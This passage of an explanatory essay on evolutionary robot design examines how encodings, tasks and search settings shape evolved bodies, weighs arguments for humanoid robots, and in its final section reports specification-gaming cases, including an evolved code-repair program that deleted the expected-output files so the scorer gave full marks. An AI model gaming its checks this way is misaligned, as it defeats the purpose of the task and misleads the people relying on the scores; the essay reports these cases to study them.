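where s_x, s_y and s_z are the values for the three axes, and G lies between 0 and 1. A high G among the winners is hard to interpret without a baseline. If random bodies from the same encoding score just as high, selection has added nothing.

The best evidence that selection can favour symmetry comes from *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021). The researchers evolved modular robots in ten runs where each robot used the controller it had inherited, and in ten more where it also had time to learn. All the runs used the same encoding, a small network that determines what goes at each location from its coordinates. The highest-scoring bodies were very symmetrical only in the runs with learning.

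The encoding alone cannot explain that difference, because it was the same in both conditions. It may still have been necessary for the result, because networks of this type readily produce symmetrical patterns, so there were many symmetrical bodies for learning to work with. To test this, researchers would have to repeat both conditions with an encoding that describes each part separately. If learning still led to symmetrical bodies, the task would be a much more likely cause.

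Earlier researchers had used the same robot parts as the 2021 study, but with an encoding made of growth rules. Selection had strongly favoured bodies with few limbs, in particular a single long limb like a snake. The robots that evolved without learning in the 2021 study had similar traits despite the new encoding, so something else, perhaps the parts or the task, must have pushed both searches in that direction. Once the robots could learn, their bodies developed differently and the best ones were more varied. The snake was therefore a good solution for robots with inherited controllers, but not necessarily for robots in general.

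### Why so many robots had four legs

When Zhao's team used RoboGrammar to search for robots to cross six kinds of terrain, most of the designs ended up with four legs, the layout engineers favour for rough ground. Zhao told MIT News that the team had wondered whether this layout was really the best, and that he now thought there might be something to it.

This could have physical causes. The score rewarded moving forward fast while keeping the body's original orientation. Four legs can hold a body steady while one or two are in the air, and each extra pair adds weight and joints to coordinate. But the encoding also favours four, because it adds legs only in pairs, apart from the optional limbs at the ends, so a body can have two, four or six.

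The program stops after applying 40 rules, and this limit may also matter. A simple four-legged walker takes 23 rules: nine for each segment with its pair of legs, two to add and join the second segment, and three for the body as a whole. Six legs take 34 and eight take 45, which is over the limit. A robot could still have eight legs if they were simpler, so the limit makes spider-like bodies harder to reach but does not rule them out.

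To help settle how much of the result comes from the rules, researchers could generate many random designs under the same limit and count their legs. If four-legged bodies were as common among these designs as among the winners, selection would have contributed little. Researchers could also raise the limit to 80 rules and see whether the winners gained legs. The strongest test would use a different encoding that could attach single legs anywhere.

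Another check is to compare the terrains, which included a frozen lake where a robot can get little grip. Legs move a robot by pushing against the ground, so any advantage of four legs on ordinary ground might shrink or vanish on ice. If the rules alone produced the four-legged bodies, those bodies should be about as common on ice as elsewhere. Zhao's "most" allows exceptions, and counting the legs for each terrain would show whether the exceptions are concentrated on the ice.

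*Multi-Objective Graph Heuristic Search for Terrestrial Robot Design* (Xu, Spielberg and colleagues, 2021) kept the grammar and changed the task. It searched for the best compromises between pairs of goals, so each search returned a range of robots, from those that favored one goal to those that favored the other. When one goal was to run with motors limited to a fifth of their normal push, the bodies became more compact, because weak motors could not support a torso on widely spread legs. With normal motors, longer legs gave faster strides. When the goals were to weave between walls and to jump, the bodies became more like frogs as jumping gained importance.

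The encoding stayed the same, so it cannot explain those changes. This is good evidence that the task affects proportions and posture. It is weaker evidence about the basic layout of segments and paired legs, which the grammar fixed for every task.

### Likenesses to other animals

In *Effects of Selection Preferences on Evolved Robot Morphologies and Behaviors*, Miras, Haasdijk and colleagues evolved both the bodies and controllers of robots and varied the selection criteria, such as speed or a diversity of bodies. Animal-like bodies and gaits appeared, though the researchers write that these were "not in any way intentionally introduced into the system".

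Designers can also bias the results without intending to, though. If the robot parts fit together most easily as a trunk with limbs, the results will look like animals. To test for this, researchers could ask observers to rate how animal-like evolved bodies and random bodies built from the same parts look, without telling them which are which. If the evolved bodies rated no higher, the encoding would be enough to explain the likeness. If bodies selected for speed looked more like animals than those selected for diversity, the task would explain some of the likeness, because both groups used the same encoding.

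Neural Graph Evolution, a method introduced in 2019, represents a robot as a graph of connected parts and reuses what controllers have learned across related bodies. According to *Co-design is powerful and not free*, it produced "intuitive designs such as finned fish and cheetah-like morphologies". The fish is the more persuasive example because a swimmer has to push water backwards, and a broad fin or tail does that well. "Cheetah-like" is harder to assess because a standard test robot is already called the Half-Cheetah, and researchers may have had that machine in mind.

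Both examples are weaker because the robots have few parts. Zhao and colleagues note that Neural Graph Evolution had worked only on designs with a few joints and links. There are not many ways to join so few parts, and a torso with something at each side and something behind will remind people of a fish. To show that swimming favours fins, researchers could evolve swimmers with several encodings, including one that doesn't make mirrored parts easier to produce, and run each encoding on a land task as well. If fins appeared with every encoding in water but with none on land, they would be hard to attribute to the encoding.

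None of these results makes the human form more likely. The four-legged walkers, frogs and fish look familiar because they resemble other animals. If these shapes have a real physical advantage, it reduces the share of good bodies that look human, at least for these tasks.

### Sixty runs and three shapes

Repeated runs show most directly how much chance matters. In *Interoceptive robustness through environment-mediated morphological development* (2018), Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft walking robots in 60 independent runs, each with a population of 24 and lasting 5,000 generations. The stiffness of each robot's material stayed fixed during its life in 20 runs, changed in response to internal stress in another 20, and changed in response to pressure in the last 20.

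Sorted by eye, the 60 winners fell into only three types. One had wide legs at the front and back, like the Greek letter Π. The second had two legs that met at a right angle, like a Γ. The third, labelled Υ, had a single rear leg attached to the middle of a flat vertical wall. It moved by pushing off with the leg, which bent the wall like a spring, then let it snap back.

The 60 runs ended in three shapes, which seems to support Conway Morris, but which shape a run reached depended partly on chance, as Gould would have expected. The Υ robots tended to travel further than the other two types, yet they were the rarest. Depending on how one counts, at most one appeared among the robots with fixed stiffness, two among those that responded to stress, and six among those that responded to pressure, for a total of at most nine out of 60, or 15 per cent. Most runs therefore ended with a type of body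 that was not the best available.

How often a shape recurs is therefore a poor guide to its quality. In the formula for the chance of a human-like result, w stood for how easily a search reaches a body. The Π and Γ robots evidently had a high w. The Υ robots may have had a low one because they depended more on having the right stiffness. When Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues replaced the evolved stiffness with random values, the Υ robots lost more performance than the others. An early Υ robot with a leg that was too soft would probably have walked badly and died out.

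The encoding could explain much of the likeness among the 60 winners. It used the same kind of coordinate-based network as the modular robots, and such networks easily produce flat walls and straight legs. The grid measured ten blocks on each side, and the wall of a Υ robot was ten blocks by ten, the largest that would fit. In a larger grid the wall might have grown or disappeared. Researchers could test for these effects by counting how often the three shapes occur among random bodies from this encoding, and by checking whether they return for the same task with a different encoding or a larger grid.

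A search method can also make all its runs agree on a design feature for reasons unrelated to physics. Debnath and Choudhury found that an early version of their search ended with two segments per leg in all 24 runs. The program repeatedly narrowed its sampling around the best designs so far, and it soon stopped trying other numbers. When they forced it to keep some variation, the runs reached six combinations of legs and segments instead of three, and the average score rose slightly, from 0.403 to 0.411. The agreement on two-segment legs had depended on a setting in the search.

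In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, one method returned exactly the same body in all 24 runs, and that body scored highest after controller training. Each of the other 27 methods returned at least 23 different bodies. A good body did recur, but only with a method that followed nearly the same path every time, so those 24 runs count as little more than one independent run.

### How searches settle early

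Searches that adjust body and controller together tend to converge very quickly on one solution, which may not be the best (Le Goff, Buchanan and Hart, *An Investigation of the Factors Influencing Evolutionary Dynamics*, 2024). Nick Cheney, Josh Bongard and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2016. The cause is the fragile match between a body and its controller that Mertan and Cheney later described.

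An invented example shows how this stops the body from evolving. A robot scores 10 with a well-tuned controller. One mutation gives it a better body that could eventually reach 14, but with the old controller it scores only 6. Another mutation improves the controller slightly without changing the body, and the robot scores 10.5. Selection keeps the second robot. The more precisely the controller fits the old body, the more a new body lowers the score at first. Soon selection rejects almost every change to the body, and only the controller continues to improve.

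Different runs can freeze at different bodies, as some of Miconi and Channon's apparently did. They can also freeze at the same body if it is easy to find early, so their convergence doesn't show that the body is best. Cheney and colleagues later proposed a remedy called morphological innovation protection, which temporarily reduces the competition a newly changed body faces so that its controller has time to adapt.

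Le Goff and colleagues tested how the rules for replacing robots affect this process. Each robot had a printed body with some mix of wheels, legs and sensors, and had one minute to visit as much of an arena as possible. The team ran five versions of the search 15 times each. When each new robot replaced the worst one in the population, the variety of bodies fell sharply near the start and soon levelled off. When it replaced the oldest, as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, variety declined more slowly. Variety lasted longest in a version that selected parents for having unusual bodies, but by the end it was similar in all five versions.

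The best robots came from a version that removed the worst, updated the population one robot at a time, and had the least varied winners, so early loss of variety did not go with poor performance here. No version reliably produced robots that were both varied and excellent. Settling early may be reasonable for a team that wants one good machine, but a researcher who wants to know how many kinds of body can do the job would miss some of them. Le Goff and colleagues limit their conclusions to this task, design space and learning method.

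The length of controller training has a similar effect. Song and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search with 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 training iterations per body, five times each, on three tasks. They measured variety as the average number of blocks that differed between the highest-scoring bodies. Variety rose almost steadily with training time, because fast learners no longer crowded out the rest. Among 250 good bodies from one task, learning speed had almost no correlation (0.05) with the best score a body eventually reached, so choosing the fast learners did not help find the best ones.

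Song and colleagues also challenge the best-known finding from Gupta's experiments, that evolution favours bodies which learn faster. In their runs, learning speed rose over the generations when training was short, most of all at 200 iterations, but stayed level at 3,000. They conclude that the trend comes from stopping the training too soon. Gupta and colleagues had said that most of their bodies had stopped improving by the end of training, but Song and colleagues point to published learning curves that were still rising. The new results show that short training can produce the trend in soft robots, but not that it did so in the earlier experiments, which used jointed bodies and different terrain. Repeating those experiments with much longer training would show whether the trend persists.

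To avoid training every body for 3,000 iterations, Song and colleagues developed a method called AdaControl. It trains a generation for 500 iterations, provisionally picks the survivors, and computes

r = average learning speed of the survivors / average learning speed of the whole generation.

If r is above 1.1, selection is favouring fast learners too strongly, so the program trains every body for another 100 iterations and checks again, up to 2,000 iterations in total. On average, training took between 584 and 1,064 iterations, depending on the task. On two of the three tasks, this method produced more varied good bodies than training every body for 3,000 iterations.

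On two of the tasks, a stricter threshold used more training and produced less variety. Song and colleagues suggest that very thorough training removes almost all the noise from the ranking of bodies, so the same few families win every time. When the ranking is noisier, a weaker body sometimes survives by luck, and its descendants may turn out to be good.

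## When a task or its users call for a human form

The robots in these searches had to cross ground, swim, or move blocks and boxes. None had to open a door, use a screwdriver or help a patient out of bed, the jobs people usually have in mind when they argue for humanoid robots. If only a human-like body can do such a job well, the objective rewards a human form even if it doesn't specify one, and the second premise of the argument against a human-like result is false. Human likeness can also enter the objective through the recordings used to train the controller, the reactions of people nearby, and the preferences of whoever designs or pays for the machine.

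### Buildings and tools sized for people

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous however much money investors spend on training them. Brooks, an MIT roboticist with decades of experience, co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial stake in the dispute.

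He quotes opponents such as the chief executive of Figure, a humanoid company, who describes a choice between millions of types of robot that each do one task and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the company's humanoid, Optimus, could generate $30 trillion in revenue. Their strongest argument is that people wouldn't have to change their buildings or tools to suit a humanoid. A machine with a person's height, reach and stride could take over an existing job in a building with stairs and narrow passages, use the tools already there, and do a different job the next day. Specialised machines might do each job better, but few households would buy twenty of them.

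However, a building made for people constrains a robot's size more than the layout of its body. A corridor limits how wide the robot can be and a high shelf sets the reach it needs, but neither requires legs. According to the BBC Science Focus column *It isn’t always the best idea to design robots that look like us*, the roboticist Laurel Riek has suggested spending the money on better access for wheelchairs, walkers and pushchairs instead. A simple wheeled robot can go wherever a wheelchair can, and disabled people would benefit too. Objects can also change. Brooks notes that parcel packaging and suction grippers have developed together, so suction cups now pick up soft packages easily.

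Stairs are still an obstacle for wheels, but a robot with legs can have more than two. *Evolutionary Continuous Adaptive RL-Powered Co-Design for Humanoid Chin-Up Performance* (Jin, Boukheddimi and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work with CENTAURO, a robot shaped like a centaur, which pushed a 120-kilogram cabinet by bracing its legs against a wall. It would be much harder for a two-legged robot to do this without falling.

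Falling is the other problem with two legs. Today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that pump energy into stiff limbs, and if the robot falls anyway, that energy can swing a metal leg into whoever is standing nearby. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He adds that half-size robots give a false sense of security, because doubling every length multiplies the mass by 2³ = 8. The energy that a toppling robot releases grows even faster. It is

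E = m × g × h,

where m is the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the distance its centre of mass drops. Since h doubles as well, E goes up by a factor of 16.

Engineers don't simply enlarge a small design to build a taller robot, so real tall robots weigh less than scaled-up small ones would. *BRIDGE* (2026) presents a humanoid that is 88 centimetres tall and weighs 13 kilograms. Enlarged to 187 centimetres, it would weigh about 125 kilograms, but RH5, the robot that Jin and colleagues used, is that height and weighs 55. If both robots' centres of mass are at the same fraction of their height, RH5 would still release about nine times as much energy in a fall as the 88-centimetre BRIDGE robot.

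A commenter under Brooks's essay, who writes as one of the makers of the humanoid robot Digit, replies that industry already accepts robots that work in a cell apart from people. The commenter calls 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that can safely leave the cell in an industrial setting. Brooks answers that all timelines are conservative until they are not. Keeping the robot in a cell addresses the danger to people but removes much of the case for a human shape, because the owner has already arranged the cell for a machine, and a machine of any shape could work there.

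### Learning from human movement

A robot that fits into a kitchen still has to learn what to do there, and people are the best available teachers. Figure says humanoids have a structural advantage because "their perspectives and kinematics mirror our own", which lets them learn directly from everyday video. Tesla has workers wear a helmet and backpack with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, and trains Optimus on the footage. Video of people is plentiful, while a robot demonstration requires a robot and an operator. If a robot with a human-like body can learn more from that video, it could outperform a mechanically better robot that has less to learn from.

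Brooks objects that video leaves out touch and force, on which human hands depend. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of a related method, in which a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times. The operator feels no forces at the wrist, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and places things to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough to fold towels, but Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as putting a shirt with an inside-out sleeve on a hanger or wiping peanut butter off one's own hand.

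Another commenter points to a woman who was born without a sense of touch, yet lives independently and has a job. Brooks replies that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that someone without touch could not reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. This is a fair objection to companies that promise to match human workers at everything, but a weaker one to a robot that only has to do some household jobs or has sensors that people lack. Missing touch data would hold back every robot that learns from video, whatever its shape.

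There is now evidence that a robot can learn from people without looking much like them. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used two-armed robots with grippers instead of hands, some on a moving base. People wearing head cameras demonstrated tasks in rooms, or with objects, that the robots had not encountered. The researchers added three to five hours of this footage per task to the robots' own training data. They treated the person as one more type of robot and matched each hand's position to that of a gripper.

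Training on videos of people raised the robots' success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32 to 71 per cent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 per cent. Robots that had only packed eggs learned from the videos to sort them by colour, and their accuracy rose from 57 to 78 per cent. The large gains appeared only when the underlying model had already trained on many different scenes, tasks and robots. Kareer and colleagues found it hard to judge from video how far a human hand was open, so the robots had to learn when to open and close their grippers from robot data alone. These robots needed little more of the human form than two arms.

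Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, studied what a five-fingered robot hand can learn from human video. They kept the robot data fixed and raised the amount of human video from 1 per cent of their collection to all of it, about 1,850 hours. On a real robot's recorded movements, the error in predicting where the wrist should go fell by about a fifth, but the errors for turning the wrist and placing the fingertips did not fall consistently. In simulated kitchen tasks, success rates rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent for one type of model and from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent for another. Each gain is only 13 or 14 more successes in 240 trials, so chance could account for much of it.

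This result partly supports Brooks, since more video did little for the fingers, but it could also support the humanoid companies. *EgoStudy* suggests that two things may have limited the gains, errors in tracking human hands and the remaining differences between those hands and the robot's. If the differences matter more, a robot with a more human-like hand would learn more from the same footage. Researchers could test this by training a series of increasingly human-like hands on identical video. So far, wrist placement transfers best from human movement, and any robot with an arm can use it.

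### Comfort and trust

Some jobs depend on how people react to the robot. Even a robot that grips well can't help a patient who refuses to let it lift her. For such jobs, the objective should include a term for appearance, and many robot makers believe this term would favour a human shape because people relate best to other people.

The BBC Science Focus column argues that a machine doesn't need a human shape for people to connect with it emotionally. Its author has found that people connect with machines onto which they can project their own traits, and argues that a few familiar cues are enough for this. People name their robot vacuum cleaners, and *Star Wars* audiences love R2-D2, which is roughly a cylinder on wheels. A human shape can backfire by making people expect human intelligence. People also apply human prejudices to humanoid robots. Researchers at the University of Bielefeld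 found that people rated a humanoid with long hair as better suited to housework and care, and less suited to technical repairs, than an identical robot with short hair.

The hair experiment is good evidence that a robot's looks change what people think of it, as the makers also believe. But suitability ratings and a film character's popularity don't show which robots people would accept help from. A better test would put the same arms on a humanoid and on a wheeled base with a simple face, then record over several weeks how often people let each one help them.

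A human form can also lead people to trust a robot more than is safe. Care work involves holding people up, washing them and getting them out of bed, all at much less than the three-metre distance Brooks recommends. A friendly human shape makes a robot worse at this work if it encourages a frail person to lean on a machine that may fall over.

### The taste of investors and engineers

Investors' preferences can determine a robot's shape before anyone compares it with the alternatives. When Brooks sought funding for his wheeled robots, venture capitalists asked why he would bother when, they said, everyone knew that two-legged, two-armed machines would take over most human jobs within two years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune in February that investors were investing billions of dollars in humanoids.

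Taste can be a legitimate reason to choose a human form, because a company that sells what its customers want has met a real objective, as a car maker does with styling. Keeping to one body also has practical advantages. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement*, list shared data, reusable controllers, larger production runs and a growing record of safety. But these advantages come from having a standard body, so a standard wheeled robot with two arms would have them too.

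Engineers' habits also influence robot bodies. The designers of the metamachines remarked that legged robots tend to resemble their builders or their builders' pets. Liu and colleagues, who want better humanoids, say that humanoid bodies commonly come from engineers' intuition and experience rather than systematic optimisation. Their example is Unitree's H1, whose arms had four joints each, too few for many handling tasks. The next version had seven per arm, but the revision took more than a year.

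Josh Bongard has questioned the habit of copying animals because their bodies fit the niches they evolved in, and a robot's task is a different niche. A human body has to grow from a single cell, digest food, fight infection and bear children. A warehouse robot does none of these things, so it doesn't need the compromises that evolved to make them possible. The argument is weaker where the robot and the animal face the same physical problem, as a swimming robot and a fish do.

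Today's humanoids have legs shaped like human legs, but they don't solve the problem of walking the way people do. Human tendons store energy at one step and return it at the next, and a pair of purely mechanical legs can walk down a gentle slope with no motor or controller. Current humanoids, which Brooks describes as stiff structures that depend on strong motors, therefore miss much of what makes two legs efficient for people.

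If people strongly preferred human shapes, we might expect a search guided only by taste to drift towards them. The zoologist Thomas Ray describes such a search in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*. He built a version of Sims's block creatures that users breed by picking their favourites, as in Dawkins's *Watchmaker*. He hoped to breed virtual pets that people could form emotional bonds with.

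The favourites Ray describes look like flowers, worms and coils, and none is a human figure. The one he developed furthest, over hundreds of generations, began as a flower-like shape and ended as a family of chains with colours flowing along their bodies. Another is a chain of 55 thin panels that folds up like an accordion, then bursts into a tapered coil. He once selected a creature that exploded, because he wanted more movement, and then bred its descendants until they stopped exploding.

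Ray's experiment reflects one man's taste, and the program influenced what he could choose. He started from random bodies, and his encoding, like Sims's, produces chains easily, so a recognisable person may never have appeared on his screen. The experiment shows that people can grow fond of shapes very different from their own, but not that they dislike human ones. The humanoid companies start from a human figure, so we can't tell from their customers' choices whether taste alone would have led to a human shape.

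### Searching within the human form

A team that has decided to build a humanoid still has to choose its proportions, joints, motors and gears, and a program can search for them. Liu and colleagues say this kind of search has barely begun. The first examples they name include 2025 studies of chin-ups, recovery from falls, and walking.

RH5 cannot do a chin-up as built, because some of its joints are too weak. Jin and colleagues left its skeleton alone and searched only for better gearing in four groups of joints: the legs and trunk, the shoulders, the elbows and the wrists. Each group had a factor d between 0.5 and 4, which changed its joints as follows:

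maximum torque = original torque × d

maximum speed = original speed / d

A joint gains torque, or turning force, in proportion to the speed it loses. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 50 sets of factors per round for up to 50 rounds, and the program tried each set on 80 simulated robots. Meanwhile, the program kept training a controller and carried the best version forward. The search took about four days on one graphics processor.

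| Joint | Original gearing | New gearing | Torque, new ÷ original | Same ratio, older search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 1:100 | 1:112 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Elbow | 2.00 mm | 1.17 mm | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Wrist | 1.00 mm | 0.26 mm | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Trunk | 5.00 mm | 1.42 mm | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Hip and knee | 10.00 mm | 2.85 mm | 3.5 | 1.7 |

(The millimetres are the pitch of the screw that drives the joint. A finer screw gives more force and less speed.)

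With the new gearing, the simulated robot could pull its head above the bar. The search did not arrive at the human technique, even with a human skeleton and a human exercise. People rely on strong back muscles for a chin-up. RH5 has nothing equivalent, so it used its legs to build momentum and needed much stronger wrists, while its shoulders hardly changed.

The older method, which stops updating its general controller once the design search begins, strengthened the shoulders instead and scored lower over six runs. As with whole bodies, which design came out best depended on how the search trained its controllers. Jin and colleagues tested the result only in simulation, and only on chin-ups. RH5's legs come from a model that engineers designed for fast walking, but the new gearing cuts the top speed of the hips and knees to 28 per cent of the original, so a robot that also had to walk would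 probably need a compromise.

The BRIDGE project, by contrast, made human likeness the objective. The team scored each body and its controller with

human likeness = exp(−(0.5 × E_kin + 0.5 × E_dyn) / 0.05).

E_kin measures how badly recorded human movements fit the robot's skeleton, and E_dyn measures how far the robot strays from the fitted movements under physical constraints. A perfect match would score 1.

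A human waist can bend forwards, lean sideways and twist, but the designers could give the robot's waist only one of these movements if it was to stay under 90 centimetres and have room for a battery. They first compared pairs of movements. The pair without forward bending fitted the recordings best, but the three errors were 0.02570, 0.02588 and 0.02593, less than one per cent apart. On that basis the designers dropped forward bending without testing it alone. Of the two movements left, twisting did better than leaning. The program started every joint with the smallest available motor, because small motors leave the body's proportions closest to a person's. It fitted a larger one only where a weak motor had clearly caused a movement to fail.

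BRIDGE scored 0.525 for human likeness, against 0.432, 0.420 and 0.388 for three other small humanoids, Bumi, K1 and ToddlerBot. Its lead is unsurprising, since the team designed it for this score and the other robots' makers did not. In a separate, more informative test in simulation, BRIDGE completed 94.8 per cent of a large set of human movements, only slightly more than K1's 92.7. The team also built a physical BRIDGE, which can balance on one leg, dance the Charleston and do a backflip. Small humanoids can thus already perform impressive acrobatics, though a backflip doesn't require the hand skills that Brooks and Holson find missing. They are also fairly cheap, with *BRIDGE* giving prices of $1,500 to $6,000 for the four robots.

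Liu and colleagues defend this kind of search with the inequality that the best result over many bodies can't be worse than the best result for any one of them, because that one is among the options. By the same reasoning, a search that could also go beyond the human outline, adding wheels or a third arm, would have an optimum at least as good, though it might be harder to find. The chin-up and BRIDGE searches improved humanoids, but neither could have shown that another form was better.

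### Which jobs favour a human form

Few jobs need every part of the human form. The case for two arms is the strongest, because many tools and containers need one hand to hold them and another to operate them, and because human demonstrations transfer to two-armed robots. Legs are useful where there are stairs, ladders or clutter that the owner cannot remove, but a robot could climb stairs on more than two legs. A head is a convenient place for cameras and a face, though either could go elsewhere.

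A robot is likely to have a complete human form when its job is to move or look like a person, as in BRIDGE, or when it performs on stage or tests protective clothing. A human form is also plausible for a general worker in an old building with stairs, where one machine has to do dozens of jobs with the existing tools. Such a worker would need hands and a level of safety that Brooks says full-size humanoids do not yet have.

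A human form is unlikely to perform best in a warehouse with flat floors, in parcel packing, in floor cleaning or on open rough ground. These tasks are narrower, and wheels, suction cups or extra legs suit them better. Care at home is in between, because it calls for gentle arms at human height and a manner that people accept, but a stable wheeled base would be safer than legs in a home that a wheelchair can enter.

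Brooks expects that within fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but that they will have wheels for feet, one, two or three arms, and often grippers or suction cups for hands. Some may have cameras in their hands, or low on the body to watch the ground. If he is right, sales of "humanoids" could grow enormously even though few of them have a human form.

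## Unexpected behaviour from optimised bodies and programs

The simulated humanoid RH5 used its legs to build momentum for its chin-up, and the robot's engineers still counted it. In other searches, the designers rejected a high-scoring result after working out how it had earned its score. An exploit scores well by meeting the letter of the objective while defeating its purpose. A high-scoring result is an exploit if the designer would reject it after understanding how it works.

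Some unexpected results are valid but unfamiliar solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised them. In one, a team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they had a program search for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk with all six feet in the air, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A robot with broken feet might need this gait.

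A simulator error is a mistake in calculating how things move, and it can hurt a design as easily as help it. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long because a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. This error only made the task harder, but an error leads to an exploit when a design gets its score from it.

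Designers can also suspect an exploit where there is none. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for routing signals that seemed too small to be correct. They expected a bug in the scoring, but when they checked the rules against every possible case, every answer was right.

### Creatures that fell over

Sims's block creatures provide the best-known exploit. According to Lehman and colleagues, he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds:

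score = d / T,

where d is the horizontal distance covered and T is 10 seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over.

Simple geometry explains why falling over scored well. When a uniform tower of height H tips over without its base slipping, its centre moves H/2 to one side, so its score over a trial of T seconds is H/(2T). In a 10-second trial, a 20-metre tower scores 1 metre per second, twice as much as a creature that crawls at half a metre per second. If the tower starts five degrees from vertical, it hits the ground in a little over four seconds, well within the trial. Doubling the height doubles the score, but the fall takes only about 1.4 times as long.

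The tower needs no controller either. The program started each body upright, so a tall one began with stored energy that it could turn into speed by falling. A mutation that lengthened a block raised the score immediately, whereas a new leg was useless until a controller moved it in a suitable rhythm. Some creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

Sims kept the scoring formula but let each body collapse before the clock started, so a tower began the trial lying down, with no height left to convert into speed. A longer trial would also have weakened the exploit, since the same fall averages only 0.1 metres per second over 100 seconds, but each test would have needed about ten times as much computation. When Sims had creatures compete for a cube, he made taller ones start further back, which discouraged them from simply falling onto it.

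Falling isn't always an exploit. Some bodies in Gupta's experiments repeatedly fell forward and caught themselves, but they kept travelling, which was the task.

### Loopholes in the score

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air.

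Sims had measured the height of whichever part was lowest at the time. The somersault would have scored low on that measure, because the head was near the ground while the foot was in the air. Whether a pole with a heavy top counted as a good jumper depended on a small difference in the wording of the objective.

The same thing happens with software. In one experiment, a program evolved repairs to faulty code and scored each version by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers found that they were still broken. One version had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every version when those files were missing.

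### Errors in the simulator

Nick Cheney and colleagues found that their simulated soft robots had evolved a body shape that exploited the simulator. The simulator calculated movement in small time steps and, to save computation, took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, adding energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

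The vibration is obvious to anyone watching the robots, but someone who saw only the scores would have thought tiny bodies were excellent walkers. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Sims had a similar problem with swimmers that twitched small body parts quickly, which made calculation errors add up to artificial thrust.

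In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that caught the plane. The software scored well if the plane stopped with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found that some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store as a number. The value rolled over to zero, so stops violent enough to destroy the aircraft were scored as if they had applied no force.

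### A circuit that depended on its chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) avoided simulator errors by measuring how real circuits behaved on a chip. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic and wiring that software can rearrange. A string of 1,800 bits configured a 100-cell corner of the chip.

The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. It had no clock to time them with, and each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeated. Thompson played five half-second bursts of each tone and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

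fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |,

so a circuit did well if its output was high for one tone and low for the other. The constants k₁ and k₂ closed a loophole. With both set to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a little credit from quirks of the measurement, and evolution could not get past it. Thompson adjusted them so that copying scored zero.

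After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other. To find out which cells it used, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether performance dropped. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Several of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

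The circuit worked perfectly over the roughly ten-degree Celsius range in which it had evolved. Outside that range, at 23.5 and 43.0 degrees, its output was wrong a small fraction of the time. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, though another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, which makes it sound more fragile than these measurements suggest.

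Whether this was an exploit depends on the goal. Thompson wanted evolution to use any physical effects available in the silicon, so for him the circuit was a success. A manufacturer that needed one design to work on every chip would probably have rejected it. Thompson planned to meet that need by scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

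### How the reality gap exposes false successes

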